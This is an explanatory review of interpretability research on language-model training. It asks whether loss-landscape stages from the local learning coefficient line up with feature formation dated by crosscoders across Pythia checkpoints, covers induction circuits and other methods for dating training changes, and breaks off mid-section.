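# Comparing loss-landscape stages with feature formation across training checkpoints

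## Two records of the same training run

During training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) many thousands of times. To find out when the network acquired a particular ability, researchers compare copies of it saved along the way. Some measure the shape of the loss around each copy and divide the run into stages at the points where that shape briefly settles. Others look inside the copies for features, internal signals that respond to a recognisable kind of input, and note when each feature appears. The two groups have worked largely apart, and it is unclear whether their methods give matching dates for the same run.

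### Steps, checkpoints and loss

The networks that matter most for this question are language models, which take in a stretch of text and assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. At each training step, the algorithm runs a batch of text through the model, scores the predictions, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one step.

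The score is usually the cross-entropy loss. At a single position in a text, this is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (natural-log units), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A model that gives equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 at every position. The training loss is the average over many positions and many texts. Because it depends on all the model's parameters, it can be treated as a surface over a space with one dimension per parameter, called the loss landscape. A checkpoint is a point on this surface, and a training run is a path across it.

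The loss curve alone is mostly not enough to date events in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, explains why. A model picks up many separate abilities at different times, and each helps on only a small share of tokens, so the overall loss can fall smoothly even when individual abilities appear abruptly. A smooth curve is therefore no evidence that nothing happened, though a very large event may leave a visible bump.

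### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token position a transformer keeps one long list of numbers, a vector, which every layer updates by addition. This running total is the residual stream. It starts as a vector that stands for the token itself, and by layer ℓ it has become

h_ℓ = h₀ + (the outputs of all attention heads and MLPs up to layer ℓ).

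Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the residual stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) applies a nonlinear transformation to the vector at each position separately. Because heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, researchers can delete the output of a single head or MLP and measure how the predictions change. This is called ablation.

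A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last vector into one score per token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts this matrix too, which makes it harder to date an ability from outputs. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B, one of the openly released models described below. After the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the model's final vector at step 1,000 scores the incorrect "is" above "are". When the same vector is multiplied by the unembedding from the end of training, "are" scores higher. The vector already held usable information about the plural subject, but the early unembedding did not convert it into the correct ranking. In this case, a date for subject–verb agreement based on the first correct output would partly reflect when the unembedding improved.

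### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually study what a model represents by looking at directions in its activations (the vectors it computes as it processes text) rather than at individual neurons. Here, a feature is a direction that is active on a recognisable kind of input, such as plural nouns. Projecting the activation vector at some position onto this direction measures how strongly the feature is present there. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects related behaviour. They also list cases in which a straight direction describes the representation poorly. The narrower definition is an approximation, but most work on features across checkpoints depends on it.

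A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The superposition hypothesis holds that models use these directions to represent far more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between the features. This would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. It is still a hypothesis, since other mechanisms can produce the same effect.

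A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that tries to undo the superposition. It takes an activation vector *h*, computes from it a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry in the list. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt vector and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature strengths. The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active on any given token, and λ sets the balance. The collection of learned directions is the dictionary. To name a feature, a researcher (or, increasingly, another language model) goes through the passages on which it is most active and describes what they have in common.

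The features in a dictionary depend partly on how it was fitted. Features can duplicate one another, and a specific feature can activate in place of a general one on some inputs. Two dictionaries fitted to the same activations from different random starting points share only some of their features, which makes it difficult to follow one feature through training. He and colleagues point out that if each checkpoint has a separate autoencoder, the feature numbers don't correspond across checkpoints, and matching them afterwards is error-prone. The usual remedy is a crosscoder, a single sparse dictionary fitted to several checkpoints at once so that each feature keeps the same index throughout.

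### The induction circuit

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-studied example in language models, and the running example here, is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Marta Kowal" near the beginning and "Marta" appears again two pages later, the circuit raises the probability of "Kowal". In the usual notation, if [A][B] appeared earlier in the text and [A] appears again, the model predicts [B].

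The circuit requires attention heads in two layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Kowal" contains information about "Marta". In the later layer, an induction head at the second "Marta" attends to positions that contain this information, including that of "Kowal", and makes "Kowal" a more likely prediction. The induction head can't match "Marta" to those positions without the copied information, so one would expect the previous-token head to form first or the two to form together.

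Researchers have dated this circuit's formation in several ways. Barez and colleagues describe a behavioural score for in-context learning, the ability to make better predictions by using earlier text. The score is the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th, so it becomes more negative as the model makes better use of a long context. In the models where researchers first studied the circuit, this score changed abruptly in the same narrow window in which the induction heads formed, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. In some controlled experiments, however, many heads turned into induction heads gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp change.

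*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows the circuit in a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. The researchers used the loss landscape to divide training into stages, then checked what the heads did in each stage. Attention to the previous token rose in the relevant first-layer heads between steps 6,500 and 17,000. The second-layer induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

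Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, studied the same phenomenon through features, using a crosscoder on a model of 6.9 billion parameters. They identified previous-token features, which are active when a particular token came just before, and induction features, which are active on the second [A] of the repeated pattern. The previous-token features arose at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and the induction features arose later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

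The order is the same in both studies, which is encouraging, but the step numbers cannot be compared directly because the models differ greatly in size and design. An induction head also differs from an induction feature. The head is a component with its own parameters, while the feature is a direction in the residual stream to which several heads and MLPs may contribute.

### The Pythia checkpoints

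Comparing dates properly requires a single run with public checkpoints. The usual choice is Pythia, a family of language models from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 models in *Pythia*, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has two versions, one trained on a large public text collection called the Pile and the other on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. Each step used 2,097,152 tokens, and each run lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

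For every model there are 154 public checkpoints:

| Steps | Number of checkpoints |
|---|---|
| 0 (before any training) | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 | 10 |
| 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on up to 143,000 | 143 |

This grid limits how precisely any change can be dated. Up to step 512, each checkpoint comes at twice the step of the one before. The next two gaps, from 512 to 1,000 and from 1,000 to 2,000, are close to a doubling, and after that the spacing becomes fine relative to the length of training so far. Much seems to change during the coarse stretch. Ge and colleagues found that most features not already present at initialisation begin to form around step 1,000, and He and colleagues place the main reorganisation of the unembedding between step 512 and roughly step 1,600. A feature that first appears at the step-1,000 checkpoint may have formed at any point in the preceding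 488 steps, during which the model saw about a billion tokens. Few studies use the whole grid. The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues cover 32 of the 154 checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000 and 12 spread over the rest.

Some papers label checkpoints by tokens instead of steps. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which fits crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time, compares Pythia-1B at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 136,000. One of its annotated features, shared by the first two of these checkpoints, is active on the word-piece "ans", as in "vans". Another, shared by the first and last, is active on the singular noun "woman".

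EleutherAI retrained the whole Pythia family after its first release. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card, the older versions of three sizes (160M, 410M and 1.4B) used batches of 4 million tokens, so the same step number in those runs corresponds to about twice as much text. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), a study of several Pythia sizes, reports a defect in the Pythia-1B checkpoints. Important work on both loss-landscape stages and feature formation uses Pythia-1B, so it is worth checking the files before repeating that work.

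### The question, and the study that is missing

The landscape method tracks a number at each checkpoint, usually the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is lower when the parameters can move more freely nearby without changing the loss. The resulting curve is used to identify stage boundaries, which are listed as training steps without descriptions. The feature method produces a list of features, each with a description and the step at which it appeared. Do unusually many features, or some important group of them, form during the stages identified by the landscape method? And does each method supply what the other lacks?

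The two records may complement each other. Hoogland and colleagues stress that their method detects a change without any prior idea of the mechanism behind it, but concede that "it remains to interpret the change." A list of features and when each one formed seems well suited to that task. A crosscoder, however, covers only the activations it was fitted to, often those of a single middle layer, whereas an LLC computed for the whole model takes in every parameter. The LLC could therefore register an event that the crosscoder misses.

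Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) come closest to asking the question in this form in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. Singular learning theory is the branch of statistics from which the LLC comes, and mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside networks. In their view, "each description supplies what the other lacks" because geometric measurements can run automatically over every component and checkpoint but cannot identify the computation that changed, while accounts of mechanisms identify it but require much manual work, one task and one checkpoint at a time. They also report that nobody had yet compared the two in a pretrained language model.

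They make that comparison in their own paper at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, for each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. But they compare against a bracket-matching circuit, which they found by ablation and similar interventions, without fitting a crosscoder. They also correlate changes in individual components instead of dividing the run into stages. Hoogland and colleagues use the LLC to divide training runs of small models into stages, but interpret those stages with hand-built scores instead of a sparse dictionary. Ge and colleagues use a sparse dictionary and date when features form. They cite singular learning theory as related work but don't measure the LLC.

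As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run both LLC stage detection and a checkpoint crosscoder on the same training run. That would be the most direct test of whether the two sets of dates agree, and the Pythia checkpoints needed for it have been public since 2023. For now, any answer has to rely on partial tests, each of which carries out one half of the comparison in full and uses a substitute for the other.

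## Stage boundaries from the local learning coefficient

The loss-landscape half of the comparison depends on the local learning coefficient (LLC). It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted Watanabe's coefficient to the region of parameter space around a single trained network and introduced a way to estimate it for large networks.

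### Volume near a minimum

Take a parameter setting *w\** at which the loss *L* has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around it. Choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is less than ε above L(*w\**). As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c and the whole number m, the multiplicity, matter less. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out and λ alone determines how fast the volume shrinks. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits of parameter precision needed to halve the error once it is small.

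The exponent λ is easy to work out for one parameter *u* with a minimum at *u* = 0. If the loss is *u*², the points within tolerance are those with |*u*| < ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is *u*⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If the loss doesn't depend on *u*, every point stays within tolerance however small ε becomes, so λ = 0. Making ε 10,000 times smaller makes the interval 100 times shorter for *u*² and 10 times shorter for *u*⁴, but has no effect when the loss doesn't depend on *u*.

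When parameters affect the loss separately, their contributions add up. A minimum that is quadratic in all *d* parameters has an LLC of *d*/2, which is the largest possible value, and each unused parameter takes away 1/2. The LLC is therefore something like half a count of the parameters in effective use. Parameters can also interact. Suppose two weights *a* and *b* in successive layers affect the output only through their product, and the best product is zero. The loss near the origin then behaves like *a*²*b*². With either weight at zero the other can take any value, and the LLC is 1/2 instead of the 1 that two separate quadratic parameters would give. (Here m = 2.)

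A more familiar way to describe flatness uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and its rank is the number of directions in which the curvature isn't zero. In the one-parameter cases the three measures compare as follows:

| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Hessian trace | Hessian rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
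| 100*u*² | 1/2 | 200 | 1 |
| *u*⁴ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| *u* unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Hessian trace is a hundred times larger for 100*u*² than for *u*², although the two differ only in the units used to measure *u*. The LLC is the same for both, and Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables alters it. The LLC also distinguishes *u*⁴ from an unused parameter, whereas the Hessian rank is the same for both. Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing the LLC as the breadth of a basin, since a basin can become broader while the LLC stays the same.

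### Free energy and the switch between solutions

The reason to expect training stages to show up in λ comes from Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting, in proportion to φ(*w*) exp(−nL_n(*w*)). Here φ is the prior, n is the number of training samples and L_n is the average loss on them. The resulting distribution is the posterior. To find how much of it lies in a region W, one integrates over the region, and the negative logarithm of the integral is the region's free energy:

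F_n(W) = −log ∫_W exp(−nL_n(*w*)) φ(*w*) d*w*.

Lower free energy means more posterior probability. For a region around a minimum *w\**, Watanabe showed that

F_n ≈ nL_n(*w\**) + λ log n,

leaving out terms that grow no faster than log log n. The volume law gives a rough explanation of the second term. The factor exp(−nL_n) is negligible wherever the loss exceeds its minimum by much more than 1/n, so the integral is about exp(−nL_n(*w\**)) times V(1/n). When m = 1, that volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant.

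The first term grows faster with n than the second, which can produce a sudden switch. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A but an LLC higher by 5. Then

F(A) − F(B) ≈ 0.01n − 5 log n.

At n = 1,000 the difference is −24.5, and nearly all the probability lies around the simpler solution A. The difference reaches zero near n = 4,170. The odds depend exponentially on the difference, so they shift quickly, from about 330 to 1 in favour of A at n = 3,500 to about 1,700 to 1 in favour of B at n = 5,000. The omitted terms can move the crossing a little (a difference of 3 between them shifts it by about 340 samples), but the loss still drops and the LLC still jumps, with long periods of little change before and after.

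Applying this Bayesian account to an ordinary training run is an analogy. The posterior covers every parameter setting and shifts as samples accumulate, whereas gradient descent moves one network along one path and can't jump to a better solution elsewhere. The number of training steps also doesn't play the same role as the number of samples, n. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning as the best-understood way to fit singular models and lists the endpoint of a gradient-descent run as the product of a different method.

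Some evidence suggests that the analogy is useful. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), small autoencoders switched rapidly between ways of encoding their inputs under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, and the estimated LLC changed abruptly when they switched. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) proves that, in gradient descent with added random noise and a small learning rate, parameters that have reached a set of equally good minima drift along it towards its more degenerate parts, and the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. The paper acknowledges that there was little reason to expect this of practical methods in advance, and its proof doesn't cover networks with non-analytic activation functions. The drift also happens at constant loss, so it is a different process from the Bayesian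 switch to a more accurate and more complex solution.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the parameters at random and measure how far the loss rises. They draw the perturbed settings from the distribution

p(*w*) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w\**‖²),

which is a localised, tempered version of the posterior. The localisation strength γ acts like a spring that keeps *w* near *w\**. The inverse temperature β controls how much the loss counts. At β = 1 it counts as much as in the ordinary posterior, and a smaller β allows settings with higher loss. Lau and colleagues choose β = 1/log n, because Watanabe had shown that at this temperature the average of nL_n(*w*) matches the free energy in its leading terms. Setting that average equal to nL_n(*w\**) + λ log n and solving for λ gives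 the estimator:

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n(*w*) − L_n(*w\**)).

The one-parameter cases confirm the formula. If the loss is *u*² and there is no spring, the average loss of the samples is 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ = 1/2. For *u*⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so λ̂ = 1/4. For an unused parameter, both are zero.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from *w\**, they repeat the update

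*w* ← *w* − (η/2) × [nβ∇L_m(*w*) + γ(*w* − *w\**)] + noise,

where L_m is the loss on a random batch of m samples, η is the step size, and the noise is normally distributed with variance η in each parameter. The gradient term moves the parameters towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out. After an optional warm-up period, the researchers average the batch losses along the chain, subtract the loss at *w\** and multiply by nβ. Each update costs roughly as much as a step of training.

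Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity, allow a direct test of LLC estimates because mathematicians have derived their true learning coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters, including at solutions found by gradient descent. Nobody knows the true value for most other networks, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between closely related models, as they did with the image classifier ResNet18. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower LLCs and better test accuracy.

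The sampler needs tuning for each network. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings fixed on one small network did not work on another, where they gave an LLC estimate of 157 ± 57. The estimate for a single dead unit was negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. Networks with billions of parameters bring further problems.

Hoogland and colleagues adjusted the estimation procedure for their two models, a small language model and a regression model. For the language model they set nβ to 21.7, because the standard choice of n/log n would be about 324,000 with 5 million training samples, and a value that large requires tiny steps and long chains. They ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint with γ = 100 and η = 0.001, and reused the same batches and noise each time to make the curve smoother. Computing the curve took about 200 GPU-hours, while training the model took about 6.

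These settings affect what the estimate means, because the spring adds its own curvature. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the formula gives 0.15 for *u*² and 0.49 for 100*u*², although the LLC is 1/2 in both cases. The estimator is therefore somewhat sensitive to curvature, which the definition of the LLC excludes. The regression model's settings (nβ = 66.7, γ = 13.3) reduce the problem, giving 0.45 for *u*². Differences between checkpoints under fixed settings are more informative than the absolute values, but a change in the language model's estimated LLC could still partly reflect a change in curvature.

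### From a curve to boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues place stage boundaries at plateaus in the local learning coefficient (LLC) curve. The idea comes from the Bayesian picture, in which the LLC holds steady while the posterior stays around one solution and changes when the posterior switches to another. In larger models they expect slower changes with only brief pauses between them, so they treat each stage as a period of change that begins and ends at a plateau.

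The method finds plateaus by fitting a Gaussian process, a standard way to draw a smooth curve through noisy points, and taking the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. It uses the logarithm because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. A boundary is a point where the slope crosses zero, or where its absolute value reaches a local minimum below a small tolerance. Without the local-minimum requirement, several neighbouring checkpoints could count as separate boundaries.

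The boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of log time and the tolerance. Once researchers fix these, the procedure needs no further judgement. Some boundaries depend on these choices more than others. The slope is zero at a peak or trough whether one uses steps or their logarithm, and the tolerance doesn't matter there. At a pause in an otherwise rising curve, the slope may never reach zero, so a stricter tolerance could remove that boundary. Four of the eight boundaries below are peaks or troughs: steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, and steps 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model.

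| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common short sequences |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads; in-context learning |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |
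| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best prediction without context |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Less robust to large inputs; layer-normalisation collapse |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Both LR3 changes continue; collapse spreads |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

LM stands for the language model and LR for the linear-regression model. The language model's loss is measured in nats and the regression model's in squared error, so only numbers within the same run are comparable.

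### The language model

The two-layer language model trained on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, with a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. In LM1 it learned bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. Hoogland and colleagues measured the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the real bigram frequencies. It was lowest around step 900, only 0.3 nats above the theoretical minimum. They suspect the small vocabulary made this plateau more prominent, since each pair of tokens is rarer in a larger vocabulary.

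During LM2, the model began to rely on its positional embeddings, which are learned vectors that encode each token's position. Setting them to zero now clearly increased the loss. Predictions for common sequences of three and four tokens also improved a lot.

The boundary between LM3 and LM4 falls partway through the formation of the induction circuit. The previous-token heads began to strengthen in LM3, and the induction heads followed in LM4. The researchers measured this by running the model on 10,000 random token sequences for each kind of head and recording how much attention the head paid to the relevant earlier token. But these heads had already begun to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream in LM2, before their attention patterns changed much, so the start of LM3 is not the first sign of the circuit. Anyone comparing when the circuit and an induction feature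 formed would have to choose which sign of the circuit to use.

A one-layer version of the model, which can't form the two-layer induction circuit, also reached its best bigram score and began to use positions at step 900. In this version, however, step 900 was the second LLC boundary, and the LLC had fallen since step 400 for reasons the researchers did not investigate closely. The LLC rose over the same period in the two-layer model, so very similar changes in behaviour at the same step accompanied opposite changes in the LLC.

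### The regression model

The second model had about 52,000 parameters, two layers and, unlike the language model, MLPs. Each of its training sequences contained up to eight pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* was a weighted sum of the four numbers in *x*, plus noise. Each sequence used its own weights for the sum, so the model had to infer them from earlier pairs to predict the next *y*.

In LR1 the model learned to predict values close to zero for every input, which is the best strategy if it ignores the earlier pairs. In LR2 it learned to use the earlier pairs. In LR3 and LR4 it kept improving on ordinary sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs.

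The layer normalisation weights also changed in LR3 and LR4. Layer normalisation rescales an activation vector and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight before passing the result to the next part of the network. In the final layer normalisation, many of these weights went to zero, and the model's prediction came to depend on only a few coordinates of the residual stream. In LR4 the collapse spread to earlier layers, especially the layer normalisation before the first attention block. It happened without weight decay or dropout, the usual techniques for keeping a network simple.

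This collapse could explain why the LLC falls. If a coordinate is always multiplied by zero, the parameters that read from it no longer affect the output and can move freely. Taken at face value, the fall of 44.1 in LR4 is equivalent to about 88 quadratic parameters becoming unused. Hoogland and colleagues propose this as only part of the explanation. The argument strictly requires the weights to reach exactly zero, and there may be other causes. They don't have a similar explanation for the fall in LM3, though they suggest it may involve interactions between heads.

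The three stages in which the LLC fell don't fit the Bayesian account well, because the loss fell too. A solution that is both more accurate and more degenerate has lower free energy at every large n, so the posterior should have favoured it from the start. A training run can reach such a solution late because it has to follow a path, and the drift towards degenerate minima described in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* is one possible mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues regard a full theory of these stages as an open problem.

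### How well the stages hold up

The stages recurred when Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with different initial weights and batch orders. All five language-model runs went through LM1 to LM4, and three of them had two further stages within LM5. All five regression runs went through LR1 to LR5, with very little variation. The main boundaries are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one run, but other architectures or datasets might not produce the same ones.

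In the regression model, the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian revealed only one of the four boundaries. The LLC and the curvature rose together early in LR2, but from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising, so at least in this model the LLC curve reflects more than curvature. The loss curve alone clearly showed the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000, so the LLC improves on the loss only for the later two.

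The researchers found no corresponding structure for two stages, LM5 and LR5. LM5 covers two thirds of the language model's training, and the loss fell by 0.34 nats, almost as much as in LM4, so the model was clearly still learning. LLC estimates were noisy this late in the run, and the hand-built scores could only detect changes the researchers had thought to measure. A crosscoder could be especially useful here, since it doesn't require a list of candidate structures in advance. LR5 is less promising because its LLC rose by 3.56, which is less than the average standard deviation of 4.2 across repeated estimates with different sampler seeds.

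Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce visible plateaus, although LLCs restricted to one component or one kind of data, as in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), can give more detail. Hoogland and colleagues have not established that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure. In the version they published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, they dropped the word "Drives" from the title and described the evidence as "suggestive".

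### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. The sampler can therefore find parameters with lower loss than the checkpoint, which pushes the estimate down, sometimes below zero. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, too large a step size sometimes made the samples drop into a different, lower-loss state. Smaller steps reduced the problem but required longer chains.

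Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they apply the estimator outside the conditions of the theory, and they defend this with empirical evidence. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate values at solutions found by gradient descent, which need not be exact minima. The autoencoder study obtained sensible estimates throughout training. In Hoogland and colleagues' own runs, the estimates were stable as long as γ was large enough. They leave open why this works, but suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different function that has a critical point at the current checkpoint.

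This is reasonable support for using the curve to find large changes, but weaker support for using it to find small ones. A strong spring keeps the samples close to the checkpoint but doesn't remove the effect of the slope. If the loss near a checkpoint is linear with gradient *g*, the formula gives −(nβ)²‖*g*‖²/γ, which is −4.7‖*g*‖² at the language model's settings. A gradient of length 0.6 would lower the estimate by about 1.7, slightly more than the whole fall in LM3. Training with new seeds wouldn't reveal this error if the gradient changed in the same way in every run. Measuring the gradient at the same checkpoints would show whether it is large enough to matter.

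## Stage boundaries from loss curves and essential dynamics

Researchers also look for stage boundaries in the loss curve and in the path that a model's outputs take over training. Neither approach needs the sampling that makes the LLC compute-intensive, so researchers could use either to check the LLC's boundaries with little extra compute.

### Plateaus and drops in simple networks

The loss barely changes during a plateau, then drops quickly. Theory explains this pattern best for deep linear networks. Hoogland and colleagues describe these networks as learning progressively higher-rank approximations of their data, picking up one independent pattern at a time.

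A small example shows why. Suppose the data contain two patterns, of strength 4 and strength 1, and the network represents each as a product of two weights. The loss is

½(4 − *a*₁*b*₁)² + ½(1 − *a*₂*b*₂)².

If the two weights in a pair start equal and gradient descent takes very small steps, their product *p* follows d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(*s* − *p*), where *s* is the strength of the pattern. The product grows slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near *s*. With both products starting at 0.001, the stronger pattern is half learned at *t* ≈ 1.0 and the weaker one at *t* ≈ 3.5. The loss therefore falls from 8.5 to a little under 0.5, levels off, and then falls towards zero. Smaller starting weights delay both drops.

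Between the drops, the network is near a saddle point. If *a*₂ and *b*₂ are both zero, changing only one of them doesn't change the loss, because their product stays at zero. Increasing both together lowers the loss. The gradient is zero at such a point even though it isn't a minimum, so training slows down nearby and then escapes. This movement from one saddle to the next is usually called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

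Hoogland and colleagues' small regression model partly fits this theory, since two of its four LLC boundaries are clearly visible in the loss. Their language model doesn't fit, because its loss never passes through clear plateaus. The theory also describes only models that become more complex, so it can't explain the stages in which the LLC fell.

### Why the average loss hides drops

An ability that helps on only a few tokens barely changes the average loss, even if it appears suddenly. If the loss falls by 2 nats on one token in every thousand, the average falls by 0.002 nats, which is too small to see on most plots.

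Plotting each token separately only partly solves this, because a single prediction may depend on several abilities. To get the tens digit of a sum right, a model has to add two digits and may also have to carry a 1. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore splits the loss both by example and by direction in parameter space, using a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation).

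They first choose the directions. At regular intervals they compute the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, excluding directions they already have. Some of these directions reflect only back-and-forth oscillation, so they discard any along which the average loss rose over training. For each example *x* and direction *b*, they then estimate how much the movement between two neighbouring checkpoints, θ_t and θ_(t+1), changed the loss:

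⟨*b*, ∇L(*x*; θ_t)⟩ × ⟨*b*, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩.

This is the slope of the example's loss in that direction times the distance the parameters moved. (The full method adds a second-order correction, which made little difference in practice.) Summing over checkpoints gives one curve per example and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups examples with similar curves, separately for each direction, so the same token can belong to several groups.

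To date a breakthrough, they find the step *t* at which

[f(*t* + Δ) − f(*t*)] − [f(*t*) − f(*t* − Δ)]

is largest, where f is the curve. A breakthrough counts as hidden if its average date within a group falls after the ordinary loss has flattened out. Two features of this rule matter for anyone comparing dates. Kangaslahti and colleagues describe the result as the start of the breakthrough, but for a falling loss the expression is largest where the drop levels off, so the sign convention needs checking. Every curve also has a largest value somewhere, which means that having a date is no proof of a sudden change.

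Their first test used a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters, trained to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits along 50 directions. The ordinary loss flattened around step 1,000.

| How they split the loss | Highest share of carry digits in any group | Share of groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| By digit only | 0.514 | 0 |
| By digit and individual parameter | 0.792 | 0.019 |
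| By digit and random direction | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| By digit and high-curvature direction, checkpoints shuffled | 0.856 | 0.304 |
| By digit and high-curvature direction (POLCA) | 0.973 | 0.355 |

Ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position (ones, tens and so on) but didn't isolate those that involved a carry. POLCA produced a group in which 97% of the digits involved a carry. Random directions did almost as well, so finding the carry digits requires splitting the loss by direction but doesn't depend much on the choice of directions.

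The dates depend far more on the directions. Only 3% of groups had a late breakthrough along random directions, compared with 36% along POLCA's. It is reassuring that the method doesn't produce late breakthroughs along just any directions, but the dates partly reflect which directions were chosen, and Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice an open question. Selection also affects the dates somewhat. For each direction, they removed the digits whose loss rose along it, on average 2,361 of the 5,000, so every remaining curve had to end lower than it began.

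They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of these had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on appositive noun phrases (as in "Paris, the capital") moved in the opposite direction to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Averaging the loss over both kinds of phrase would partly cancel these movements. Grouping by ordinary loss revealed only very early breakthroughs. They made the random-direction comparison only for the arithmetic model, so it is unclear how many of the 22 results could be due to chance.

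POLCA gives more information than the LLC about what changed, because each date comes with a list of examples. The list shows what the model got better at, but not which internal structure was responsible. The method also needs closely spaced checkpoints. The Wikipedia run had one every 200 steps, whereas Pythia's are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, and Kangaslahti and colleagues expect a weaker signal at wider spacing.

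### Essential dynamics

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, the first version of the paper with the LLC stages, used a second method on the same two models. They borrowed its name, essential dynamics, from the study of how protein molecules move. It works as follows:

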